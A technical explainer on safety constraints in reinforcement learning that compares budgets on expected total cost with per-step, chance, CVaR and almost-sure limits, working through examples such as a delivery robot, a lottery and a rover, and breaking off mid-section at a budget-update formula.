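# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning: budgets on expected total cost and limits at every step

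## Costs, budgets and per-step limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earns the most. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to do this without unacceptable harm, either during the trials or afterwards. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) identifies four uses of the term: consistent performance, respect for constraints, agreement between the agent's objective and its designers' intended one, and openness to human intervention. Constraints have become the prevalent formalism, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025). They are attractive because a designer can write a safety requirement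 as an inequality, which a policy either meets or fails.

There are two main kinds of inequality constraint. One caps the agent's expected total harm over a run, and the other caps its harm at each step. Both use the same model of an agent in its environment and a number that measures harm.

### A delivery robot and its costs

A robot might carry parcels along the corridors of an office building in episodes of 1,000 steps. At each step, its control program observes a state $s$ (the robot's position and speed, its destination and the people nearby) and picks an action $a$ (a command to the wheels). The robot then arrives in a new state $s'$, which depends partly on chance because people move about. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function $P(s'|s,a)$ for the probability of each next state,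 a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The Markov assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for acting, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted return:

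$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for an average over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's transitions. Discounting gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

To account for the people in the corridor, the designer adds a second number, the cost $c(s,a)$, which here is 1 for each step the robot spends too close to a person and 0 otherwise. An episode's total cost is the number of such steps. The budget $d$ is the largest total cost the policy may have, and for the robot $d = 25$, or 2.5% of an episode. This figure comes from research on simulated robots. For example, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the mean cost to 25.0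 in all its tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark suite for safe reinforcement learning.

Costs need not be 0 or 1. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) allow any value from 0 to 1 and point out that their theoretical results require costs that are never negative. A negative cost at one step could cancel out harm at another.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gives two reasons to keep cost separate from reward rather than subtract a penalty from the reward for every step the agent spends too close to a hazard. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty that produces a safe policy by the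 end of training does not ensure that the agent behaves safely during training.

They also considered the objection that people have to write cost functions too, and can write them badly, so a constraint may only move the problem of specifying what one wants from one function to another. They replied, partly as a conjecture, that a cost for striking a human should carry over from task to task far better than a reward for assembling one particular product. That is plausible, but it does not fully answer the objection. If the robot's sensors miss small children, the robot records no cost for getting too close to them, and no constraint on that cost will protect them.

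### A budget on expected total cost

A Markov decision process with cost functions and limits on them is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Its standard form is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. Safe reinforcement learning took this framework from Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which deals with a controller that has several objectives at once, such as short delays and high throughput in a queue. Ray and colleagues called it the de facto standard in 2019, and recent work on training methods, such as *SGPC* (2026), still starts from it. A task with several kinds of harm has several cost functions, each with its own limit. The policies that stay within all the limits make up the feasible set. Kushwaha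 and colleagues assume that this set is not empty, and whoever writes the limits has to make that assumption true.

The constraint can add up costs in different ways, and the meaning of $d$ depends on which is used. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums costs over a fixed number of steps without discounting, as in the robot's budget of 25 steps in 1,000. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also list a limit on the mean cost per step, which for the robot would be 0.025. The discounted sum is the most convenient for theory because it gives cost the same mathematical structure as reward, but it is also the easiest to misread.

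Suppose an engineer wants a robot to be too close to someone for at most 25 steps in a 1,000-step episode, but trains it under the discounted constraint with $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and $d = 25$. A robot that is too close at every step has a discounted total of about 100, so one whose lapses are spread evenly over the episode can be too close for 250 steps before its total reaches 25. A discounted limit of about 2.5 would match the engineer's intention for evenly spread lapses, but it fails if the lapses come late. A robot that keeps its distance for 500 steps and is too close for the other 500 has a discounted total of roughly 0.65.

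Cost can be discounted at a different rate from reward. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate discount factor for cost, as in the formula above. With $\gamma_c = 1$ and a fixed episode length, the constraint applies to the plain, undiscounted count.

### A limit on every step

Some requirements have nothing to do with totals. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass rests on a stable surface. Whether it may let go depends on the state at that moment, and one mistake is irreversible. Kushwaha and colleagues add the torque limits of a robot arm, the permitted altitudes of a drone and the maximum dose of a drug. The constraint that fits these cases is the state-wise constraint:

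$$\Pr_\pi\big[\,c(s_t,a_t)\le w\,\big]=1\quad\text{for every step } t$$

Here $w$ is the largest cost allowed at any one step. Many authors call this limit an instantaneous constraint. With the delivery robot's cost of 0 or 1, the only useful choice is $w = 0$, which means that the robot never comes too close to anyone. A graded cost allows other useful limits. If the cost is how many metres the robot intrudes into a one-metre zone around each person, $w = 0.2$ lets it come as near as 80 centimetres. The limit can also vary with time. Wachi and colleagues include a version with a separate threshold for each step, and give the example of a speed limit that changes during a drive.

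Control engineers tend to write the limit as a function of the state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the condition $h(x)\le 0$, where $x$ is the state and $h$ is positive only in unsafe states, and in all of them. For the delivery robot, $h$ could be one metre minus the distance to the nearest person. In that paper, both the dynamics and the policy are deterministic, so the condition does not involve probability.

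Requiring a constraint to hold with probability one is strict in a stochastic environment. If there is any chance that someone will step out of a doorway straight into the robot's path, a policy that drives past the doorway violates the constraint, even if nobody ever steps out. Theoretical work therefore often uses a weaker requirement. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) describes instantaneous constraints as ones that must hold with high probability at each time step.

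Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez divide per-step limits into explicit and implicit ones, according to how they can be checked. An explicit limit, such as a torque limit, has a closed formula that a program can evaluate immediately. A limit is implicit when the system is too complicated for such a formula, so the agent has to learn a function that predicts whether a state and action are acceptable. A rule against any action that will lead to a collision three seconds later is usually implicit.

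### Constraints between the two

Three other forms of constraint are each stricter in some way than a budget on average cost, but they still allow some costly steps or episodes.

A chance constraint caps the probability that a violation happens at any point in an episode:

$$\Pr_\pi\big[\,c(s_t,a_t)>w\ \text{for some } t\,\big]\le\delta$$

With $w = 0$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at most 5% of the robot's episodes may include any steps too close to a person. Wachi and colleagues call this a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps of an episode together. But Ray and colleagues use "chance constraint" for a cap on the probability that the *total* cost reaches some threshold. Under that constraint, the robot could come too close for a few steps in every episode and still comply.

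A constraint on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average total cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, if the robot runs 1,000 episodes, the 100 with the most steps too close must average 25 such steps or fewer. The same measure is common in finance, where it is used to limit a portfolio's expected loss in its worst cases.

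An almost-sure constraint on total cost keeps the sum and removes the average:

$$\Pr_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big]=1$$

With no discount, the robot may spend at most 25 steps too close in any episode. Wachi and colleagues trace the recent study of this form to two 2022 papers by Aivar Sootla and co-authors. This form suits resources that run out. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate cumulative limits with an electric car, whose energy use must stay below what the battery holds until the car reaches a charging station. The limit has to hold on every trip, not just in expectation, because charge left over from one trip doesn't help a driver stranded on another.

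### Three meanings of "state-wise"

Zhao and colleagues use the definition given above, that every step the agent actually takes stays within the limit. Other authors have used "state-wise" for two weaker conditions.

One of them limits only the average cost at each time step:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c(s_t,a_t)\big]\le w_t\quad\text{for every } t$$

If $w_t = 0.025$ for the delivery robot, it may be too close to someone at step 400 in an average of 25 out of every 1,000 episodes, and the same goes for each other step. Wachi and colleagues class an algorithm named SCPO, for state-wise constrained policy optimisation, under this form. The average may also be taken over actions. Ray and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Gal Dalal and co-authors as a separate constraint for each state, on the cost averaged over the actions that the policy might take there. Wachi and colleagues list the same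 method among those for the strict, probability-one limit. Because careful readings of one paper can differ like this, a reader has to check the formula rather than the label to know what a method enforces.

The other condition concerns the future as seen from a given state. Ma and colleagues define "statewise safety" as a limit on the expected discounted cost from each starting state $s$ onwards:

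$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]\le d\quad\text{for every feasible } s$$

*Feasible Actor-Critic* criticizes the standard CMDP for also averaging over starting states, which allows a policy to be unsafe from some of them as long as the others make up for it. Suppose the delivery robot begins half its episodes at a quiet loading dock, from which it averages 5 steps too close, and half outside the canteen, from which it averages 45. The overall average is 25, so the robot is within budget. The definition in *Feasible Actor-Critic* requires the average from each starting state to be within budget, so the robot fails because of the canteen. This definition still uses averages, so some episodes from each starting state may go far over 25.

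The word "feasible" in that formula excludes starting states from which no policy could succeed. Ma and colleagues give the example of emergency braking in a car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car will hit it whatever the policy does, so the collision should not count against the policy.

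In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, a "state constraint" is a limit on the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states. Despite its name, this is a budget on an average, like the delivery robot's 25 steps.

### Surveys and software

Several surveys since 2023 separate limits on total cost from limits at every step. Zhao and colleagues cover only state-wise constraints and present their survey as the first to do so. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez divide all constraints into cumulative and instantaneous ones. Kushwaha and colleagues assume a limit on expected total cost unless they note otherwise, and describe per-step limits as a significantly harder alternative. Wachi and colleagues instead mainly distinguish constraints on an expected value from constraints that must hold with probability one. They therefore group the almost-sure limit on total cost with the strict per-step limit,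 whereas a division into cumulative and instantaneous constraints separates them.

The widely used open-source libraries mostly implement two forms of constraint, the budget on expected total cost and the almost-sure limit on total cost, according to a 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which describes one of these libraries, from Peking University, lists 33 entries in its table of algorithms, with only six under "other formulation". Those six are three methods in two versions each, and two of the three, Sauté and Simmer, aim at the almost-sure limit on total cost. For strict per-step limits, the survey lists only code released with the original papers, and for some methods no code at all. A user who sets the cost limit to 25 in a standard algorithm from one of these libraries is therefore usually setting a budget for the average total cost per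 episode.

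## What each kind of constraint lets a policy do

A budget on expected total cost limits only the average cost across a policy's episodes, so two policies with the same average can behave very differently from one episode to the next. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a task small enough to check by hand.

### Two policies with the same average

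The task has two actions. Each time the agent goes left, it earns one unit of reward, incurs one unit of damage and stays where it is. Going right ends the episode. Suppose the designer treats damage as the cost, does not discount it, and sets a budget of $d = 5$.

The agent is in the same state at every step. A memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state, therefore comes down to one number, the probability $p$ of going left. It goes left $p/(1-p)$ times per episode on average, which is 5 when $p = 5/6$. Since every unit of damage brings a unit of reward, the best memoryless policy uses up the whole budget and earns 5 on average. The probability that an episode contains more than $n$ lefts is

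$$\Pr[N>n]=\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{n+1}$$

About 33% of episodes do more than 5 units of damage, and about 2% do more than 20. One episode in six ends immediately with no damage and no reward. The worst 10% of episodes average about 17.6 units of damage, so the policy would fail a CVaR limit of 5.

Now suppose the limit of 5 has to hold in every episode, with probability one. The best policy goes left five times and then right. It does 5 units of damage and earns 5 units of reward every time, which is the same expected reward with none of the spread. The only memory it needs is a running count of the remaining budget. Castellano and colleagues prove that memoryless policies are not enough for this kind of constraint. In this example, any $p$ above zero leaves some chance of six lefts in a row, so the only memoryless policy that complies always goes right and earns nothing.

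The policy that counts to five also meets the expected budget, so that budget allows the wide spread but does not require it. The spread arises because most algorithms search only among memoryless policies, and in this task every memoryless policy that earns 5 has it. They do this because of a classical result, which Castellano and colleagues cite from Altman's book, that under a constraint on expected total cost a memoryless policy can match the expected reward of any policy with a memory.

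In a second version of the task, going left does damage only 60% of the time. The best memoryless policy then goes left with probability 0.89 and earns 8.3 on average, but it earns nothing in about 11% of episodes. A policy that goes left until the fifth unit of damage also earns 8.3 on average and never earns less than 5. The stricter constraint doesn't reduce the average reward here because reward and damage come in a fixed proportion. When the behaviour with the highest reward is also the most harmful, an expected budget lets an agent earn more by concentrating its cost in a few episodes.

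### One crash in a hundred episodes

Suppose the delivery robot's designer adds a cost of 1,000 for crashing into a person. A robot that crashes in one episode out of 100 and otherwise keeps its distance has a mean cost of 10, so it stays within a budget of 25. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a milder example with the same mean, in which 90 episodes have a cost of zero and 10 have a cost of 100 each. The paper's tests found a similar pattern in trained policies, where one standard method had a mean cost of 19 overall but 139 in its worst 10% of episodes.

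There is a limit to how often an expensive episode can happen. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, gives

$$\Pr_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\ge x\Big]\le\frac{d}{x}$$

With a budget of $d = 25$ on expected total cost per episode and a cost of $x = 1{,}000$ per crash, up to 2.5% of episodes can contain a crash. An operator who runs 10,000 episodes could see 250 crashes without exceeding the budget.

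Discounting lets a policy crash much more often within the same budget if the crashes come late in the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 500 has a weight of $0.99^{500}\approx 0.0066$, so a crash then counts as 6.6 instead of 1,000. A robot that crashed at step 500 in every episode would meet a discounted budget of 25. Even a discounted budget of 2.5, which suits lapses spread evenly over the episode, would let it crash at that step in 38% of episodes.

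A guarantee that holds "with high probability" may still allow individual episodes to exceed the budget, because the probability may not refer to episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the randomness of learning and of sampling models of the environment, every policy the agent executes during training meets the budget $d$ on *expected* cost. The paper states that individual trajectories may exceed $d$, and $2\delta$ does not bound the share that do. A policy that meets its expected budget can also take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

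### Pricing the disaster

A defender of budgets can reply that the designer in the crash example set the cost of a crash too low, at only 1,000 times the cost of one step too close to someone. If one crash in 100 episodes is intolerable, the designer should have given crashes a higher cost. With a crash cost of 10,000 and an undiscounted budget of 1, the probability of a crash is at most 1 in 10,000 by Markov's inequality, and any other cost the robot incurs lowers that bound.

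Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) formalized this idea in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They mark some states as error states, define a policy's risk as the probability of entering one, and show that this risk can be written as a cumulative cost with its own threshold. For example, if entering an error state has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the total cost is 1 in episodes with an error and 0 in the rest, so its undiscounted average is the probability of an error. They applied the method to a tank that has a randomly varying inflow and feeds a distillation column.

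If an episode continues after the policy leaves the safe region, a budget on expected total cost can be stricter than a limit on the probability of leaving. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, with a suitable cost, the budget implies such a limit but is not equivalent to it. Suppose each step outside the region costs 1 and the budget is 0.05. At most 5% of episodes can include a departure, because each of those episodes costs at least 1. But a policy that leaves the region in 1% of episodes, for ten steps each time, has a mean cost of 0.1 and exceeds the budget.

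Mathematically, an expected budget can rule out frequent disasters if the designer assigns each disaster a high enough cost. This works when the designer knows what cost to assign, or at least what probability of disaster is tolerable, and when the training program can estimate the expected total cost reliably. A simulator in which the tank overflows often enough to count would meet both conditions.

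One obstacle is that Wachi and colleagues cap the cost of a step at 1. A designer who has already given a cost of 1 to a step too close to someone cannot give a crash a higher cost. If the crash also costs 1, a budget of 25 allows a crash in every episode. The designer can get around this by dividing everything by 10,000, so that a crash costs 1, a step too close costs 0.0001 and the budget is 0.0001. This leaves the constraint unchanged, but the learned estimate of cost must now be extremely accurate. An error of 0.001 would not matter with a budget of 25, but it is ten times a budget of 0.0001.

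Discounting also weakens the effect of assigning a high cost to a crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 with a cost of 10,000 has a discounted cost of about 66. A budget of 1 then allows that crash with a probability of up to 1.5%, about 150 times the 0.01% the designer intended.

The most serious difficulty is that some disasters are too rare to sample. According to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), showing by random testing that a policy fails less often than some rate $\epsilon$ takes at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes, or 10,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. A robot that crashes once in 10,000 episodes on average has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 without a crash, so ruling out that crash rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 crash-free episodes. The policy also keeps changing during training, so evidence about an earlier version may not apply to the current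 one.

An agent trained under a cost budget may not learn to avoid a disaster that is missing from its data. Many methods for training under a budget use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while the agent is over budget and falls when it is not. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a one-step example in which this mechanism fails. A safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, an unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the budget is 0. The agent chooses actions using a learned model of cost. The model's data happened to contain no unsafe events, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the agent picks the unsafe one for its higher reward. Real costs now exceed the budget, so the multiplier rises after every update. But it multiplies a predicted cost of 0 for both actions, so raising it doesn't change the agent's choice.

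A cost model can also be wrong about events it has seen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) studies costs inferred from people's judgements of which behaviour is better. When the true costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are very large, a standard model that assumes a symmetric distribution underestimates their average. The policy can then appear to comply with the limit while its true average cost exceeds it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated future cost as a key reason agents break their constraints during training.

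*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that constraints on expected cost overlook rare events with a high impact. The expectation itself includes every event, weighted by its probability, but an estimate from a limited number of episodes can miss the rare ones. Raising the cost assigned to a disaster helps if the designer set it too low, but not if the agent has never encountered the disaster. In that case, a per-step limit doesn't help either if the agent has to learn from experience which actions break the limit, because it needs the same missing experience.

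### Harm that adds up under a per-step limit

A per-step limit prevents a large cost at any single step but lets small costs add up. If the limit is 1, a policy that incurs a cost of 0.9 at each of 1,000 steps complies, and its total cost is 900.

The delivery robot can do something similar. If the limit lets it intrude up to 20 centimetres into the one-metre zone around a person, it can follow the same person down every corridor at a distance of 81 centimetres. The person could reasonably object, but the limit applies to each step separately, so it allows any number of these intrusions.

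A budget is the right constraint when harm adds up over time, as with machine wear, energy use, delay, and exposure to noise or radiation. In most of these cases no single step matters much, and any per-step limit would be arbitrary. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of an energy budget for an autonomous rover and a limit on the length of dialogues between people and an AI system.

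The right limit also depends on whether a low total in one episode can make up for a high total in another. An operator with 500 rovers pays for wheels out of one maintenance budget, so light wear on one rover offsets heavy wear on another, and a limit on the average is appropriate. One worker's low radiation dose does not offset another's high dose, and spare charge in one electric car does not help another whose battery is empty, so these cases call for a limit on the sum in every episode.

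Preventing some harms requires both kinds of limit. Loud noise can damage hearing in a single burst or gradually over a working life, so a designer can cap both the level at each moment and the total exposure.

### Plans that stop being the best plan

An expected budget averages over everything that might happen, so it can require strange actions from an agent that already knows part of what has happened. The standard example comes from *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996). *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) presents the example with its numbers and replies to it.

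A process starts in state $x$. With probability 0.5 it enters a group of states it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state $y$, where the agent makes its only decision. Action $a$ leads to a region that pays \$10 per step, and action $b$ leads to one that pays \$20 per step but spends 10% of the time in bad states. The constraint limits the expected long-run frequency of bad states to at most 0.125.

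From the start state $x$, action $b$ gives a frequency of $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.1=0.15$, which is over the limit of 0.125, so the agent must plan to take $a$. If the process reaches $y$ and the agent solves the same problem again from there, $b$ gives a frequency of 0.1, which is within the limit, and twice the reward of $a$. The agent should then take $b$, even though the best plan from $x$ was to take $a$.

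In a Markov decision process without constraints, an optimal plan remains optimal from every state it reaches. This property is Bellman's principle of optimality, and the usual methods for computing plans rely on it. Researchers call a plan time consistent if the agent never has a reason to revise it along the way.

Chong and colleagues reply that the agent at $y$ is not facing the same problem, because part of the constraint has been spent on the way there. The limit that remains at $y$ is

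$$d_y=\frac{d-\Pr(\text{not }y)\times(\text{bad frequency if not }y)}{\Pr(y)}=\frac{0.125-0.5\times0.2}{0.5}=0.05$$

Under a limit of 0.05, action $b$ is ruled out and $a$ is optimal again. A general version of this result has been proved. Under standard conditions for optimality, the best plan from the start remains best at every state it can reach, as long as the limit is adjusted in this way.

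"Spent" is an odd word, though, because a process that reaches $y$ has not visited any bad states. The missing part of the limit went to the other branch, which the process did not take. Chong and colleagues acknowledge this objection and quote Alexander Shapiro's requirement that optimal decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the limit is for. Suppose 1,000 machines run this process and a regulator caps their combined rate of harm. About 500 of them enter the bad region and use up most of the allowance, so the ones that reach $y$ should be more careful. But if the limit is meant to protect whoever is near one particular machine, what happens to the others doesn't matter, and there's no reason to refuse $b$.

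### Squander or save

The adjusted limit can also become looser, as Chong and colleagues show with a lottery example. A person has a small chance of winning. A winner decides whether to squander or save the money, and a loser decides whether to buy a yacht. The constraint limits the overall probability of going broke to at most 0.3.

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a version with complete numbers, in which the choice is between squandering and saving in either case. The probability of winning is 0.1. Squandering after a win leads to certain bankruptcy and saving to a 5% chance of it. After a loss, the chances are 40% and 20%. The satisfaction from squandering and saving is 50 and 30 after a win, and 20 and 10 after a loss. There are four plans that do not involve chance:

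| After a win | After a loss | Probability of bankruptcy | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | Save | 0.185 | 12 |
| Squander | Save | 0.28 | 14 |
| Save | Squander | 0.365 | 21 |
| Squander | Squander | 0.46 | 23 |

Only the top two policies meet the limit, and the better one is to squander after a win. A person who wins the lottery is then certain to go bankrupt, even though the constraint was meant to prevent bankruptcy. This is allowed because a person who loses and saves has only a 0.2 probability of bankruptcy, below the limit of 0.3, so the adjusted limit after a win is $(0.3-0.9\times0.2)/0.1=1.2$. No probability can exceed 1, so there is effectively no limit after a win. The less likely the win, the higher the adjusted limit.

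If the person can choose at random, the best plan changes to saving after a win and squandering after about 64% of losses, which gives an average satisfaction of 17.75. The problem remains, though, because anyone who loses has a 33% chance of bankruptcy, which is more than 30%.

One remedy is to make the remaining limit part of the state and update it as events unfold. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, prove that this restores time consistency for a constraint on an expected final outcome. Chow and Pavone use a similar device, which they call the risk-to-go, and report that the optimal plan is then to save in both cases, with a satisfaction of 12. But their own figures allow a better plan. Limits of 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss have an expected value of 0.28, which satisfies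 their constraint, and let the person squander after a win for a satisfaction of 14. Tracking the limit ensures that the agent has no reason to change its plan later, but the plan can still be reckless in unlikely situations.

### A rover that drives into the rocks

Ho and colleagues found the same behaviour in problems where the agent cannot observe its surroundings directly. In their example, a rover has to pass through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A gives a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B is certainly clear. The budget for expected damage is 5, and the rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time.

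Suppose the sensor indicates rocks in tunnel A. The chance of rocks rises to 80%, and the expected damage to 8. The rover could take tunnel B at no risk to its wheels, yet the optimal policy sends it into tunnel A, because the sensor indicates a clear tunnel just as often, with an expected damage of only 2, and the average of 8 and 2 is exactly 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They trace it to the problem's formulation rather than to any algorithm, so a better optimizer would only find the behaviour more reliably.

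Replanning along the way doesn't fix the problem. In a simplified version, the optimal plan earns 12 and a more cautious plan earns 10. A rover that starts on the optimal plan and replans when its sensor indicates rocks switches to the cautious action and earns less than 10, so it would have done better to follow the cautious plan from the start.

Ho and colleagues solve this by applying the budget at every point in the episode. Whatever the sensor has indicated, the expected damage so far plus the expected damage still to come must stay within 5. The rover may enter tunnel A after a clear reading, when the expected damage is 2, but not after a rocky one. A limit on the worst case would keep the rover out of tunnel A after either reading, because even a clear reading leaves a 20% chance of rocks. Ho and colleagues consider that too conservative for an agent that is always somewhat uncertain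 about where it is.

### When no policy can comply

Haviv recommended dropping the average and requiring each run to meet the limit with probability one, which he called a sample-path constraint. This works well in the lottery example because squandering after a win would break the limit on that run, however rare the win. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* had earlier compared the two forms for long-run average cost and found that they are equivalent for some classes of problem but lead to different policies in many others. They coincide when every run settles into the same long-run pattern, because the average over time is then the same for each run. They differ in Haviv's process because it splits into regions that a run can never leave.

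But in Haviv's example, no policy can satisfy the strict form. Half of all runs enter the region where bad states take up 20% of the time, whatever the policy does. A delivery robot that has to pass doorways has the same problem if it must never come too close to anyone. Training under such a constraint cannot find a policy that satisfies it, and a designer who sees the training fail may not realise that the constraint is the cause.

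Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only the consequences of decisions. In Haviv's example, this puts a limit on each of the two regions that the agent can choose between at $y$, and none on the region that it enters by chance. Action $b$ then meets the limit and is the best choice from both $x$ and $y$, so the inconsistency disappears. *Feasible Actor-Critic* applies the same principle when it exempts a car that starts too close to an obstacle to stop. However, with action $b$, the overall frequency of bad states is 0.15, above the 0.125 that the designer originally set out to allow.

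## Turning one kind of constraint into the other

Widely used training software mostly enforces limits on total cost, but many safety requirements concern a single step, or the chance that anything goes wrong in an episode. A designer can often handle these requirements by rewriting one kind of constraint as the other. Some of these conversions are exact, and others produce a constraint thousands of times stricter than the designer wanted.

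### From an average to a probability

Suppose the delivery robot's operator wants at most 1% of episodes to include any step too close to a person. This is a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.01$. It is awkward to train under, because whether an episode contains a violation depends on all its steps together, whereas reinforcement-learning algorithms work with quantities that add up step by step. The number of violations does add up. Let $N$ be the number in one episode, which is the robot's undiscounted total cost. Markov's inequality with a threshold of 1 gives

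$$\Pr_\pi[N\ge 1]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[N]=\sum_t \Pr_\pi[\text{violation at step }t]$$

A budget of 0.01 on the expected count therefore guarantees the 1% cap. If a run lasts 1,000 steps, this budget allows an average of one violation per 100,000 steps. Wachi and colleagues trace the conversion to a 2015 paper by Masahiro Ono and co-authors on robots for space exploration.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) builds a training method on this bound. The expected number of violations has the same form as expected reward, so standard algorithms can handle it. The paper also explains why it isn't enough to require that the robot be safe at 99% of steps on average. In a 1,000-step episode, that allows an average of 10 violations, so a robot that commits exactly 10 in every episode meets the requirement without ever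 completing an episode safely.

Discounting makes the required budget far smaller, because with $\gamma_c=0.99$ a violation at step 1,000 adds only about 0.00004 to the total. To cap the chance of a violation at any point up to step $T$, Paternain and colleagues prove that a discounted budget of

$$d=\gamma_c^{T}\,\delta = 0.99^{1000}\times 0.01\approx 4.3\times10^{-7}$$

is enough. That is about 4 in 10 million. A violation at the very first step has a weight of 1, so under this budget it can happen in only about 4 episodes in 10 million, some 23,000 times less often than the operator asked.

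The mismatch arises because discounting is equivalent to ending each episode at random, with probability $1-\gamma_c$ after every step. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, such episodes last about 100 steps on average and only 4 in 100,000 reach step 1,000, so late violations add almost nothing to the expected count. For a guarantee over 1,000 steps, it is better to add up costs without a discount, or at least to use $\gamma_c = 0.999$, for which the budget is 0.0037.

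Even without discounting, the bound works in only one direction, as the earlier example of ten-step departures showed. The expected count is the probability of any violation multiplied by the average number of violations in episodes that have at least one. The budget is too strict by a factor of exactly that average, which is ten in the example. Conversely, a robot that meets the 1% cap could average as many as 10 violations across all episodes, because a bad episode can contain up to 1,000.

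The same factor determines whether any policy can meet the budget. Paternain and colleagues ensure that one can by assuming a policy for which the fraction of episodes that leave the safe region is at most $\delta$ divided by the number of steps, here 1 in 100,000. Such a policy averages at most 0.01 violations per episode, even if every departure lasts a whole episode. A designer who wants to guarantee at most a 1% chance of leaving the safe region may therefore need a task in which some policy can achieve 0.001%.

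Assigning a cost only to the first violation removes the slack. To do this, the designer adds a flag to the state that records whether a violation has already happened, and gives later violations a cost of 0. The count is then 0 or 1, and its average equals the probability of a violation. Geibel and Wysotzki got the same result by ending the episode at the first error. But a robot with such a flag has no further incentive to back away once it has come too close.

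### A budget of zero

If costs are never negative, a budget of $d=0$ on expected total cost is equivalent to a hard constraint of zero cost at every step, with or without discounting. This is because the total can average zero only if it is zero in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. Any state-wise constraint can be written as a zero budget by using a cost that is 1 when the constraint is violated, such as when $c(s,a)$ exceeds a per-step limit $w$, and 0 otherwise.

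Training is harder under a zero budget. The convergence proof that Paternain and colleagues give for their method assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have an expected total cost strictly below the budget $d$. No policy can do this when $d=0$, because total cost is never negative.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

An almost-sure constraint on total cost also has an exact per-step form. The agent starts with the budget $\eta_0=d$ and updates what remains after every step:

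$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}$$

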